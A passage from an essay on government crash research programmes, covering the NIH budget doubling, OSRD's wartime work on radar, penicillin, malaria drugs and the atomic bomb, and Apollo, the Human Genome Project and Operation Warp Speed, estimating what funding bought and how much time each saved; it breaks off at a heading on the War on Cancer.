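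The doubling's effect on research itself is less clear. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing steadily after 1999, without speeding up. Biology and medicine's share of American scientific articles did not grow between 1995 and 2005 either, despite their larger share of the money. Freeman and Van Reenen think the NIH got less science than it would have from a steadier rise, but say they cannot rule out more or better work, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The article counts also end only two years after the doubling, too soon to include much of the work it paid for.

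### Why a fast rise costs more

Freeman and Van Reenen use economists' model of factory investment to explain the trouble. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5% of them leave each year, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. If a government wants 1,500 scientists within five years, the field must recruit 150 in the first year and 170 in the fifth. Once it has 1,500 scientists, it needs only 75 recruits a year. Annual openings for newcomers therefore fall by more than half, even if the government never cuts the budget. If the field had grown over twenty years instead, annual recruitment would have peaked at 99 before settling at 75.

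Growing quickly also raises adjustment costs, which are the costs of changing size, such as disrupting existing laboratories, hiring people and installing equipment. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that doubling the speed of growth more than doubles these costs. For example, if they rise with the square of the number of laboratories opened in a year, opening one laboratory a year for five years costs 5 units in total, while opening all five in one year costs 25.

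Freeman and Van Reenen therefore advise governments to choose the share of national income they want to spend on research and move towards it smoothly, rather than make a doubled budget the goal. They suggest that universities could put part of each grant into a reserve that supports researchers when budgets level off. They would also favour younger scientists over equally good older ones, because the young have more years to use what they learn from a project.

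This is good advice for a permanent expansion, but the model leaves out the value of getting a particular result early. If a vaccine would save thousands of lives a month, opening five laboratories at once may be worth five times the adjustment cost. In a shorter account, *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology), the two economists accept that a sharp rise is sometimes better than steady growth. Even then, a crash funder can plan for the end of the programme. Recruits who know how long the money will last, and have some support afterwards, are less likely to spend the final year looking for another job.

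### Evidence that public money adds research

Other studies find that public research money does produce results and can also increase private research. Azoulay and colleagues traced extra industry patents to NIH grants and, as Myers reports in the lecture, also found that the grants increased firms' total R&D investment. Firms that patented more in one area did not patent less in another, so the grants seem to have added to private research instead of just redirecting it.

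*The intellectual spoils of war?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) studied rich countries and French firms, and found that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D leads to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded R&D in the same industry or firm. If a government spends $100 million on research in an industry and private firms spend $200 million, an extra $10 million from the government would lead the firms to spend another $10 million to $12 million.

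Governments may support industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Moretti and colleagues therefore used predicted changes in defence R&D, reasoning that much of that spending is driven by military priorities rather than an industry's commercial prospects.

Moretti and colleagues' result can hold alongside Goolsbee's finding that government spending crowds out private research by making scientists more expensive, although the two seem to conflict. A firm may learn from public research, or share equipment with it, and decide to do more of its own even though staff cost more. Some of the extra private spending could be higher pay, since a firm that gives its scientists a 5% rise reports more R&D spending without doing more research. But Moretti and colleagues also found that the additional private R&D raised productivity, which higher salaries alone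 would not do.

Very large programmes do not always have large economic effects. Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, found that research by NASA's contractors during the space race only modestly increased manufacturing output and employment in space-related industries. These effects are a poor measure of how well the programme achieved its goal of reaching the Moon.

In *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, Mansfield reviewed estimates of the return to society from industrial R&D. The first such study, which included commercial failures, found a median return of 56% a year. The return on additional spending, which matters more when deciding whether to increase funding, was generally between 30% and 50%. Mansfield called the studies "very frail reeds" on which to base policy, but thought it remarkable that they agreed so well.

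Returns can be this high even when some research is wastefully duplicated. Jones and Williams built a model that included duplication and companies' incentive to take over each other's markets, which both encourage too much research, as well as the benefits that inventors cannot capture, which lead companies to do too little. Companies still did too little research in almost every version of the model, except when duplication was extremely strong and interest rates were very high. Their earlier work had estimated that the best level of R&D spending was at least four times the actual level. A large increase in spending can therefore be worth paying for even when it brings a particular result forward by much less than one would expect from the budget.

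## How much time did the wartime research programmes save?

The atomic bomb probably arrived between four and ten years earlier than it would have without the Manhattan Project, the American crash programme that built it. Wartime programmes also sped up work on radar, penicillin and the control of malaria among troops, but the time they saved is harder to estimate. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) contributed to all four, although some of the work began before it existed.

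### How OSRD worked

In June 1940, as France was falling to Germany, Vannevar Bush and three other leading science administrators proposed that the government put scientists to work on weapons. Bush won President Roosevelt's approval in less than ten minutes. The new National Defense Research Committee began with eight members, no other staff and no precedent. A year later Roosevelt made it part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine and could pay for development as well as research. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) puts OSRD's total spending at $536 million, or nearly $8 billion in 2020 prices, spread over more than 2,500 contracts. That was ten to a hundred times what the whole federal government had previously invested in science, but OSRD never had more than about 1,500 people.

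Gross and Sampat describe six choices that OSRD had to make. The first was what to fund, and military needs decided this. Scientists in each division met officers who knew the problems in the field and turned their ideas into proposals. A committee voted on the proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. OSRD mostly avoided basic research because there was no time for it. In the words of James Conant, one of its leaders, "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account".

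Second, OSRD chose who should do the work. It surveyed the country's laboratories and favoured those that could deliver fastest, preferably without new staff or buildings, using cost only to break ties. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) alone received 23% of the money. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD research had already involved 78% of the country's top physicists. Most of the growth in OSRD's budget came later, so it could not have used that money to recruit many more of them.

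OSRD paid for research through a new kind of contract. A laboratory agreed to study a problem and report by a certain date, but it did not promise a working device, and it chose its own methods. Contracts were short, often six months, and OSRD extended them if the work went well. OSRD could review a proposal within a week, and researchers usually started weeks or months before the contract was signed.

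To persuade companies and universities to take part, OSRD also covered their overheads, at first by adding 50% of labour costs for universities and 100% for companies. Several companies still refused to sign because the first contracts let the government decide who would own their inventions. OSRD then let most companies keep their patents, as long as the military could use the inventions for free.

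The last two choices were how closely to coordinate the research and how far to follow it into production. OSRD was heavily involved in both coordination and production. It circulated progress reports among laboratories, exchanged results with Britain through an office in London, and found manufacturers for trial batches. It also sent scientists to the front, because soldiers who tested new devices on their own often misused them or drew the wrong conclusions.

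### Radar

Physicists already knew in 1940 how to detect an aircraft by bouncing radio waves off it. Very short waves, or microwaves, promised much better radar, but American researchers could not generate them with enough power. That autumn a British mission brought over the cavity magnetron, which could, as part of an exchange of military secrets. Bush's committee decided in October to create a radar laboratory at MIT, and work began on 10 November. By January the staff were tracking planes from the roofs of MIT buildings.

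The laboratory grew from perhaps 20 scientists to more than 4,000 employees. OSRD concentrated the work in one place because the parts of a radar set have to work together, and it did not fund rival designs as it did for the bomb. It could separate the problem of jamming enemy radar, so it gave that to a laboratory at Harvard with up to 800 staff. Some were biologists and chemists retrained as radar technicians.

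OSRD's money paid for work on more than 100 radar systems for land, sea and air, and by 1945 the military had bought over $3 billion worth of radar. But the laboratory was still small when it got its first set working, about two months after it opened, and it had been given the crucial component. A much smaller programme might have produced the first set almost as soon, though it would have taken far longer to develop 100 systems. A comparison with Britain cannot show how much time the funding saved, because Britain and the United States shared their results throughout the war.

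### Penicillin and malaria drugs

Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928 that a mould produced a substance, penicillin, that stopped bacteria growing. An Oxford laboratory purified it about a decade later but could not make enough to test it properly in people. The laboratory's head, Howard Florey, went to the United States for help in 1941 after failing to get British companies to produce it during the war.

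OSRD's medical committee backed both growing the mould in bulk and making penicillin chemically. It thought the chemical route more promising and gave it more money, but only the mould worked in time. Sampat (2022), in *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation*, quotes a wartime official's account of the results. The United States did not have enough penicillin to treat one patient in the summer of 1941, and had just enough for one the following spring. By the Normandy landings in June 1944, it had enough for the Allied forces and some civilians. Monthly output then rose more than fivefold in a year, to nearly 650 billion units. Each patient needed about a million units.

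OSRD paid for little of this directly. The main drug companies funded their own work on the mould, and private firms paid nearly three-quarters of the $30 million spent on new plants. The government helped them get scarce equipment, arranged exemptions from competition law so that they could work together, and bought the product at a profitable price. Even so, companies were slow to share what they learned, and the official in charge of expanding production later said a freer exchange would have sped up progress. Running two approaches at once may also have caused some delay, because companies reportedly hesitated to build mould plants that a cheaper chemical method might make obsolete. Scherer's model of parallel paths does not account for this possible delay.

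Mass production thus took three years from Florey's visit, after thirteen years in which hardly anyone had been able to use the discovery. Comparing the two periods exaggerates the programme's effect, because nobody had purified penicillin for most of those thirteen years and the war itself had kept British firms from making it. The programme could plausibly have saved several years, but there is no good way to tell when drug companies would have succeeded without government help.

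The malaria programme was a much broader search. Soldiers needed protection from the disease, and Japan's capture of Java in 1942 cut off nearly all the American supply of quinine, the standard treatment. A German substitute called atabrine had been on sale in the United States since the early 1930s, but doctors feared that the American version was too toxic. OSRD therefore spent more than a fifth of its medical budget on malaria, mostly looking for a better drug. Researchers tested over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people.

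The army used atabrine. By 1943, further research had shown that it was safe at the right dose. General Douglas MacArthur in effect ordered his troops to take it, and malaria cases fell sharply by 1944. Chloroquine, the best of the other drugs, came too late for the war but transformed treatment afterwards. The search through thousands of compounds therefore saved the army no time, and its problem was solved by a much narrower study of an old drug. OSRD could not have known this in advance, and would have needed the other compounds if atabrine had proved dangerous.

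### The Manhattan Project

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result and calculated that each split, or fission, released an enormous amount of energy for a single atom. Fission also releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction that, if fast enough, would make a bomb explode.

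The main obstacle was obtaining the material. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain such a reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only about 1% heavier, so separating the two is very difficult. In 1941 American chemists identified an alternative, plutonium. It forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a nuclear reactor, which nobody had yet built.

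Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him that Germany might be working on a bomb. Its first grant, in February 1940, was for $6,000. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling 2010), shows how doubtful American scientists were. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. In May 1941 a panel of leading physicists advised Vannevar Bush that a bomb was possible eventually, but certainly not before 1945.

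Scientists in Britain were more hopeful. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had calculated that a bomb would need much less uranium-235 than people thought. By July 1941 a British committee had concluded that about ten kilograms would be enough, that an existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that the bomb could be ready in about two years. *Industrializing a small field*, an essay on scientific mobilisation, recounts that the head of the American committee had put the British reports in his safe without showing them to his colleagues. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain that summer to find out why nothing was happening, and persuaded several leading American scientists to act. In October, Roosevelt told Bush to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost.

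By May 1942 OSRD was considering four ways to make the material. One used magnets to separate the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones. Another, gaseous diffusion, forced uranium gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly faster. A third spun the gas in centrifuges, and the fourth made plutonium in reactors. OSRD's scientists could not tell which was best, so they recommended pushing all four towards full production. The British committee had recommended only gaseous diffusion and dismissed the others.

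The Army took charge of construction that summer, and in September it chose Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, to lead the project. In November Groves and his colleagues dropped the centrifuge, which kept breaking down, and decided to build full-size factories for the other three methods without first testing them in pilot plants. On 1 December Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. The next day, Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction, in an experimental reactor that would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

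Starting construction this early meant settling the factories' designs before the research was finished. Engineers had to make many changes later, and the plants repeatedly shut down during trial runs. Starting early was also expensive. In 1941 the physicists had estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million, but the two main separation plants eventually cost about $1 billion.

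Backing several methods of enriching uranium proved even more useful than its supporters had expected, because no single method worked well enough on its own. The engineers used three in sequence. A method based on temperature differences, which they had earlier set aside, raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.86%. Gaseous diffusion then raised it to 23%, and the magnets to 84%. If the Americans had followed the British advice to rely on gaseous diffusion alone, they might not have had usable uranium in 1945.

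The scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had planned to set off a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In the summer of 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors contained an impurity that would make such a bomb go off too early and mostly fizzle. The plutonium works, which accounted for about a fifth of the project's cost, would be useless without another design. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganised it around a much harder design, implosion, in which explosives on all sides squeeze a ball of plutonium to more than twice its normal density. The first test succeeded about a year later, on 16 July 1945. A uranium bomb of the simpler gun design destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, and a plutonium bomb hit Nagasaki three days later.

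The Manhattan Project's monthly accounts show how fast its spending grew. A reader posted them from the official history in a comment on *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013).

| Year | Army spending on the project | Stage of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1942, from August | $16 million | Choosing methods and sites |
| 1943 | $345 million | Building the factories |
| 1944 | $939 million | Construction peaks and production begins |
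| 1945 | $610 million | Full production, test and use |
| 1946 | $281 million | Reduced operation after the war |

Nearly all of the 1942 figure was a transfer to OSRD for research. The workforce grew just as quickly, from very few people in late 1942 to 125,310 in June 1944, and then fell as construction ended. Many workers did not stay long, so about half a million people worked on the bomb during the war. Turnover among construction workers at the plutonium site averaged 20% a month.

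Only about 8% of this money paid for science. Of the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945, $74 million went to Los Alamos and $70 million to other research and development, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Most of the rest paid for factories to make uranium-235 and plutonium, so the money mainly shortened the time it took to turn a physical principle into an industry. Groves also got the project the highest priority for scarce labour and materials, without which the money would have bought much less.

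### How much sooner did the bomb arrive?

Forecasts made before the large spending began do not show how much time the programme saved, because most already assumed a major effort. The British expected a bomb by about 1943, and Bush told Roosevelt in March 1942 that one was possible in 1944. By December he had moved the date to the first half of 1945. The project finished later than its supporters had hoped.

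Almost three years passed between the discovery of fission and Roosevelt's instruction to Bush, but only two years and seven months between his approval of the full programme, in December 1942, and the first test. An earlier crash programme would have saved some of the first three years, but not all of them. Chemists identified plutonium only in February 1941, so nobody could have ordered a factory for it in 1939. But research at the pace of 1940 would never have produced a bomb, because no laboratory could separate kilograms of uranium-235 on a budget of a few hundred thousand dollars. That required factories, so the date of the bomb depended on when a government would agree to pay for them.

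Germany's government never gave its atomic bomb research crash funding, although its scientists started at about the same time as the Americans and understood the problem well. When the army reviewed their work in early 1942, it judged a bomb feasible but too slow, costly and risky for a war that it expected to win soon. Germany continued with a small reactor programme and was hardly closer to a bomb in 1945 than in 1939. This supports the view that good physicists without crash funding would not have succeeded during the war. It does not establish how long they would have needed in peacetime, and Germany's worsening position in the war would have hampered even a large programme.

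The Soviet Union had only a modest programme until Hiroshima. Stalin then authorised a crash effort and promised its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, anything he asked for. Wellerstein cites estimates that the effort employed about 600,000 people in all. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the crash effort began. Carnegie Council (2010) notes that Western governments had thought a Soviet bomb was at least several years away.

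Those four years are a poor guide to how long the work would normally take, partly because espionage sped it up. According to The New York Review of Books, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on detailed information about the project, and Kurchatov decided to follow the American route. Carnegie Corporation (1995) reports that the historian David Holloway believes stolen secrets saved the Soviet programme months or even years. The military history site Weapons and Warfare suggests one to two years but offers little support for that figure.

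Hiroshima also proved that a bomb would work, so unlike Bush with Roosevelt, Kurchatov did not have to persuade Stalin to gamble on an untested idea. This advantage is harder to measure than the benefit of espionage, but it may have been larger, because without it Stalin might have waited years before committing the money. The Soviet programme was itself a crash programme, provoked by the American one, so it does not show when the bomb would have arrived if nobody had rushed.

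These comparisons still allow a rough estimate. Suppose the United States had continued small-scale research during the war and begun a full programme in 1946. At the speed of the Manhattan Project, which took about three years, it would have had a bomb around 1949, four years later than it did. At the Soviet speed, with two years added because it would have had no stolen secrets to use, it would have had a bomb in 1952, a delay of seven years. A peacetime government might also have hesitated, or built one type of factory at a time, which could easily have added several more years.

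The lower end of this range assumes that a second crash programme would have been as fast as the first, which is optimistic. The historian Wellerstein's essay, also called *The Manhattan Project*, notes that no later nuclear weapons programme has matched its speed, even though a bomb was by then known to be possible. Wellerstein also thinks the American decision to build one was improbable. Bush reported directly to Roosevelt, who approved the programme apparently without consulting anyone else, and a more normal process could easily have delayed or stopped it. If Wellerstein is right, the time saved could be well over ten years.

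The project nevertheless came close to missing its own deadline. Wellerstein points out that a few more months' delay could have meant no bomb before the war ended. When a few months matter that much, it can make sense to pay for factories that may turn out to be useless. Gross and Sampat (2021) argue more generally in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* that spending too little on research in a crisis is likely to do far more harm than spending too much.

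### What made the war unusual

Gross and Sampat observe that politicians who want to repeat the wartime success usually have the Manhattan Project in mind and overlook the dozens of other programmes OSRD ran. They think OSRD's methods are still useful but warn against applying them to every urgent problem. They acknowledge that nobody can say for certain which features of the wartime effort were essential.

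OSRD had an unusual advantage in its single main customer, the military, which explained what it needed, tested the results, bought them and ordered people to use them. Soldiers disliked atabrine because it discoloured their skin and upset their stomachs, but a general could make them take it. A government that wants millions of households and companies to adopt a new technology has no such power, so Gross and Sampat doubt that the OSRD approach would be enough for a problem like climate change.

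Scientists were also unusually willing to help. Nearly all of them had friends or relatives in the armed forces, and many worked long hours on problems that someone else had chosen. OSRD's division heads were typically volunteers. Companies lent their best researchers at cost, although the disputes over patents show that their patriotism had limits. The country also had an undamaged economy, and OSRD's forerunner had started work almost eighteen months before Pearl Harbor. American science was small enough for Bush and his colleagues to know most of the best people.

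Most importantly, OSRD mainly applied science that already existed, such as fission, penicillin and the principles of radar. Its vaccine research shows how much this mattered. Scientists had isolated the influenza virus and learned to grow it before the war, and within two years of the start of OSRD's medical programme the US could produce 10 million doses of vaccine for the Army. They had no comparable earlier research on anthrax, and the wartime effort to develop a vaccine for it fell short.

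## How did Apollo, the Human Genome Project and Operation Warp Speed meet their deadlines?

Apollo landed people on the Moon five months before its deadline, the Human Genome Project finished two years early, and Operation Warp Speed helped produce Covid-19 vaccines within a year. All three were well funded, but money explains only part of their speed. A change in how NASA tested its rockets probably saved more time than the extra money its managers requested would have, and the genome project depended on machines that did not exist when it began.

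### Apollo

In spring 1961 President Kennedy approved a plan to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. The United States then had 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*. Engineers understood the physics and were already developing the Saturn rocket. But a few months earlier, a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee had found that no rocket then planned could land a crew on the Moon and bring them home, and it did not expect a landing until about 1975 (*Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space*, 1960).

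The official history *Chariots for Apollo* gives the programme's funding by fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | Apollo funding |
|---|---|
| 1961 | $1 million |
| 1962 | $160 million |
| 1963 | $617 million |
| 1964 | $2.24 billion |
| 1965 | $2.61 billion |
| 1966 | $2.97 billion |
| 1967 | $2.92 billion |
| 1968 | $2.56 billion |
| 1969 | $2.03 billion |

At its peak in 1966, Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts total spending to 1973, including salaries and ground facilities, at $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars.

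Kennedy wanted to know what going faster would cost. In an October 1962 letter, NASA (1962) told him it was aiming for a Moon landing in late 1967. An immediate extra $427 million might bring that forward by six months, and a "crash, high-risk effort" by a year. The Bureau of the Budget then estimated the cost of these options in a *Memorandum for the President*. Its yearly figures, added together, give an unusually clear example of the trade-off between time and cost.

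| Target date | Total cost, fiscal years 1963 to 1967 |
|---|---|
| Late 1967 | $15.1 billion |
| Mid-1967 | $15.1 billion |
| Late 1966 | $16.9 billion |

The first six months would have cost nothing overall, because NASA would have spent the same money sooner. The next six would have cost $1.8 billion, or $300 million a month. In its letter, NASA estimated higher costs for the later years of the crash plan than the Bureau did, so the real cost was probably even higher.

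These were only target dates. James Webb, the head of NASA, thought the chance of meeting any date set so far ahead was no better than even. The crash plan left no room for a serious test failure, and NASA and the Bureau agreed that its chance of success was too small to justify the cost. Webb did not consider the existing plan a crash programme, although Apollo already had the government's highest priority rating and far more money than NASA had ever had.

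Apollo's schedule slipped anyway. George Mueller, who took over human spaceflight at NASA in 1963, calculated that at the current pace the first landing might not happen until 1971. His predecessor had wanted more than $400 million to speed up the program, but Mueller decided to change the tests instead.

Rocket engineers normally tested one stage at a time, flying a new first stage with water in place of the upper stages and adding a working second stage only after the first had flown successfully. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, Mueller (1963) ordered them to fly every stage of the new Saturn V working from the first launch, with a complete spacecraft on top. Wernher von Braun, who directed the centre that developed the rocket, recalled in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that this "sounded reckless", but there was a good reason for it. Water takes up much less room than the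 same weight of liquid hydrogen, so a rocket carrying water would be shorter than the real one and would behave differently in the air. If the engineers had to fill the upper stages with hydrogen to get the shape right, they might as well fire those stages too.

Von Braun's team had expected at least ten flights without a crew, and a landing on perhaps the seventeenth flight. NASA flew only two without a crew, and the sixth Saturn V carried Apollo 11 to the first landing. Mueller's schedule spaced most launches about two months apart, so eleven fewer flights saved about 22 months. Without those flights cut, the July 1969 landing would have happened in May 1971, which fits Mueller's forecast. In a note published with Mueller's order, an editor more cautiously credits it with saving "at least several months".

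"All-up" testing, as NASA called it, also saved money because it required fewer rockets, but it reduced the safety margin. If the first Saturn V had exploded, NASA would have lost three new stages and a spacecraft at once, and might not have known which part had failed.

The lander replaced the rocket as the slowest part of the programme. According to NASA, a Lunar Module fit to land on the Moon was not ready until summer 1969, and more money would probably not have helped, because its designers had basic technical problems to solve. That is plausible but hard to check. NASA did not choose a flight plan that needed a separate lander until 1962, and the lander's funding peaked in 1967, a year after Apollo's as a whole. Choosing that plan earlier might have saved time, even if a bigger budget would not have.

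On 27 January 1967, a fire in an Apollo capsule killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen, and the crew needed at least 90 seconds to open the hatch. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, in *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), found poor workmanship and weak quality control. The first crewed flight slipped nearly 20 months, from February 1967 to October 1968, and NASA's estimate of Apollo's total cost rose by $472 million.

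The committee blamed overconfidence, since NASA had tested and flown earlier spacecraft in pure oxygen without trouble. Critics blamed the deadline, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions. Webb's testimony gives their view some support. He told the committee that the redesigned capsule included changes based on things NASA had known at the time of the fire but could not have acted on "without major change in the whole schedule". The fire may have delayed the landing by much less than 20 months if the lander would have held it up until mid-1969 anyway.

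Apollo reached the Moon about six years earlier than the 1960 panel had forecast, but the forecast was crude. The panel assumed that the Moon rocket would follow Saturn by seven years and take just as long to develop. It also assumed that a government would pay, but President Eisenhower, who commissioned the study, was unwilling to. Kennedy paid because of the race with the Soviet Union, and told Webb in 1962, "I'm not that interested in space". Without the race there might have been no landing for decades. Dreier (2026) points out in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that Apollo is still the only programme to have landed people on the Moon.

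### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with a plan to read all three billion chemical letters of human DNA within fifteen years. Biologists had known how to read DNA since the 1970s, but the work was slow and expensive. American funding for the project grew steadily, according to figures listed by Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

| Fiscal year | US funding | Fiscal year | US funding |
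|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $87 million | 1997 | $267 million |
| 1991 | $135 million | 1998 | $304 million |
| 1992 | $164 million | 1999 | $316 million |
| 1993 | $169 million | 2000 | $361 million |
| 1994 | $190 million | 2001 | $395 million |
| 1995 | $223 million | 2002 | $434 million |
| 1996 | $243 million | 2003 | $437 million |

The $3 billion often quoted as the cost of the human genome was the projected budget for the whole Human Genome Project, which also covered work on bacteria, worms and mice, new technology, computing and ethics. Sequencing human DNA took only a small fraction of that budget, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Budget*.

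The Human Genome Project was ahead of schedule early on, and its managers had to revise their first five-year plan in 1993 because of unexpected progress, according to the Department of Energy, which ran the American programme with the NIH. They announced a rough draft in June 2000 and the finished sequence in April 2003. The latter still left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not read. Researchers did not fill in most of that until 2022.

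Better sequencing machines probably did the most to help the Human Genome Project meet its deadline. In 1990, reading one letter of DNA to the final standard cost roughly $10, so reading three billion letters would have cost $30 billion. By the end of the project the price was about ten cents a letter, or $300 million for the whole genome. No plausible budget increase in 1990 could have done as much as this hundredfold fall in price. But the effects of money and machines are hard to separate, because the project paid for some of the new technology and was a large, reliable customer for the rest.

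The Human Genome Project gained a private competitor late, in May 1998, when the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years. They planned to break the whole genome into fragments, read them all and have computers put them back in order, whereas the public project first worked out where larger pieces belonged. Five months later the public project published a new plan that moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003. Its funding rose by only 19% between 1998 and 2000, so a sudden, large increase in money cannot explain the faster pace. The rivalry seems to have made the project's leaders concentrate on producing a draft quickly, using machines like those Celera was buying. The same announcement in 1990 could not have started such a race, because no machines were fast enough then.

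The original finishing date was a guess about how long a publicly funded programme would take, so it is a poor baseline for the time saved. A rough alternative is to estimate how long a much smaller programme would have had to wait for prices to fall. If the price of sequencing falls a hundredfold in thirteen years, it halves about every two years, and a funder with a tenth of the sequencing money could afford the same work six or seven years later. The wait would have been longer if the project's own spending helped lower the price. It could also have been much shorter, because Celera might have produced a genome in the early 2000s without any public programme, although the company made heavy use of the project's published data.

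### Operation Warp Speed

The American government announced Operation Warp Speed in spring 2020 to develop, approve and deliver hundreds of millions of doses of Covid-19 vaccine by the end of the year. Regulators authorised the first vaccine for emergency use on 11 December, so the research met the deadline, but only about three million Americans had received a dose by New Year.

Most of the money went through BARDA, a small agency that pays for late-stage development of emergency medicines. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, report that BARDA had authority to spend less than $3 billion over the five years to 2018. By spring 2021 its Covid contracts came to $26.5 billion, about three-quarters of it for vaccines. In roughly one year, it had committed more than forty times its earlier annual average.

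Scientists knew a great deal at the start. After outbreaks of two related coronaviruses, SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012, they had identified the spike protein on the surface of these viruses as the best vaccine target and learned how to hold it in the right shape. Other researchers had spent decades studying messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a protein, and in 2005 had found how to stop the body reacting badly to it. This work allowed the American company Moderna to design a vaccine within days after Chinese researchers posted the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. No regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine before, so it was far from certain that this one would work.

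Warp Speed's managers supported two mRNA vaccines, two that use a harmless virus to deliver genetic instructions, two made of viral protein, and two they did not announce. Using different types reduced the risk that every vaccine would fail for the same reason. Suppose each type has a 50% chance of being suited to the coronavirus, and each vaccine of a suitable type has a 60% chance of working. Six vaccines of one type would give a 50% chance of at least one success, while two vaccines of each of three types would give an 80% chance.

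Companies shortened some steps of development a great deal and others hardly at all.

| Step | In 2020 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Design and first injection | Nine weeks for Moderna | Much faster, thanks to earlier research |
| Small trials, then large ones | Companies prepared large trials while small ones were still running | Overlapped |
| Recruiting volunteers | About three months for Moderna's 30,000 | Faster, with more money and many willing people |
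| Gap between doses | Three or four weeks for the mRNA vaccines | Not shortened |
| Safety follow-up | At least two months after the last dose for half the volunteers | Shorter than for full approval, but no budget could reduce it |
| Factories | Companies equipped them during the trials | Overlapped |
| Official review | Three weeks for the first vaccine | Much faster than the usual months |

The trials also finished quickly because so many people were catching the disease. A vaccine trial compares infections in people who got the vaccine and people who got a placebo, and it cannot end until enough of them have fallen ill. The Pfizer-BioNTech trial reported on 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. If 20,000 people get a placebo and 0.5% of them fall ill each month, 160 cases take about seven weeks. At a tenth of that infection rate, they would take 16 months. A funder can partly make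 up for a low rate by recruiting more volunteers, but keeping the wait at seven weeks would require ten times as many.

### Paying for factories before the results

Warp Speed accepted the risk of waste and paid companies to build factories and make doses while the trials were still running. It also agreed in advance to buy doses if the vaccine succeeded.

This was cheap compared with the cost of waiting. Gross and Sampat cite an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion by the end of 2021, or roughly $700 billion a month. If getting vaccines a month sooner avoided even a tenth of a month's losses, it was worth $70 billion, more than three times what BARDA spent on vaccines.

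Economists including Susan Athey and Michael Kremer estimated in 2021 that the capacity to make three billion courses of vaccine a year was worth about $17 trillion to the world, or some $5,800 a course. Capacity for another billion would still have been worth roughly $600 to $1,000 a course, when governments were paying $6 to $40 a course. By this measure, even Warp Speed spent too little. According to Gross and Sampat, less than 1% of the nearly $3 trillion the US government had spent on the pandemic by March 2021 went to research on vaccines and treatments.

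The time Warp Speed saved is harder to estimate. The first vaccine took eleven months to develop, compared with a previous record of four years, but it would probably have arrived at about the same time without the programme. Pfizer, whose vaccine was the first that American regulators authorised, took no Warp Speed money for development, only a promise to buy doses. Britain, China and Russia also had vaccines in use by the first days of 2021. This speed did depend on years of earlier research and the worldwide emergency. Warp Speed did more to speed up mass vaccination, probably by several months, because factories were already producing doses when the trial results came in. It also supported other vaccines in case Pfizer's failed.

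### How the pandemic response differed from the wartime one

Gross and Sampat think Warp Speed resembled OSRD's programmes in its parallel funding, its early factories and the government's willingness to pay for applied work. They also compare the posting of the virus's genetic sequence to the British mission that brought the magnetron to America in 1940.

They also find large differences. OSRD worked on dozens of problems for one customer, the military, while the pandemic response concentrated on drugs and vaccines that the whole population had to be willing and able to get. Private companies did more of the government-funded research in the pandemic than in the war. The Allies shared their results during the war, but the United States did not work with China or Russia on vaccines. No American body set priorities for research on questions such as masks or reopening schools.

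Coordination was weakest for treatments. Many research teams ran separate trials of the same drug, hydroxychloroquine, and competed for a limited number of patients. During World War II, OSRD's medical committee decided which investigators got patients and scarce penicillin.

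## Why have other crash programmes fallen short?

Crash programmes have usually fallen short when they tried to build something before anyone understood how it could work. Four examples are the American War on Cancer, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, the American Strategic Computing Initiative and Europe's Human Brain Project. None reached its main goal by the date its supporters had hoped for. But cancer research has since saved many lives, and the other three trained people and left useful technology.

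### The War on Cancer

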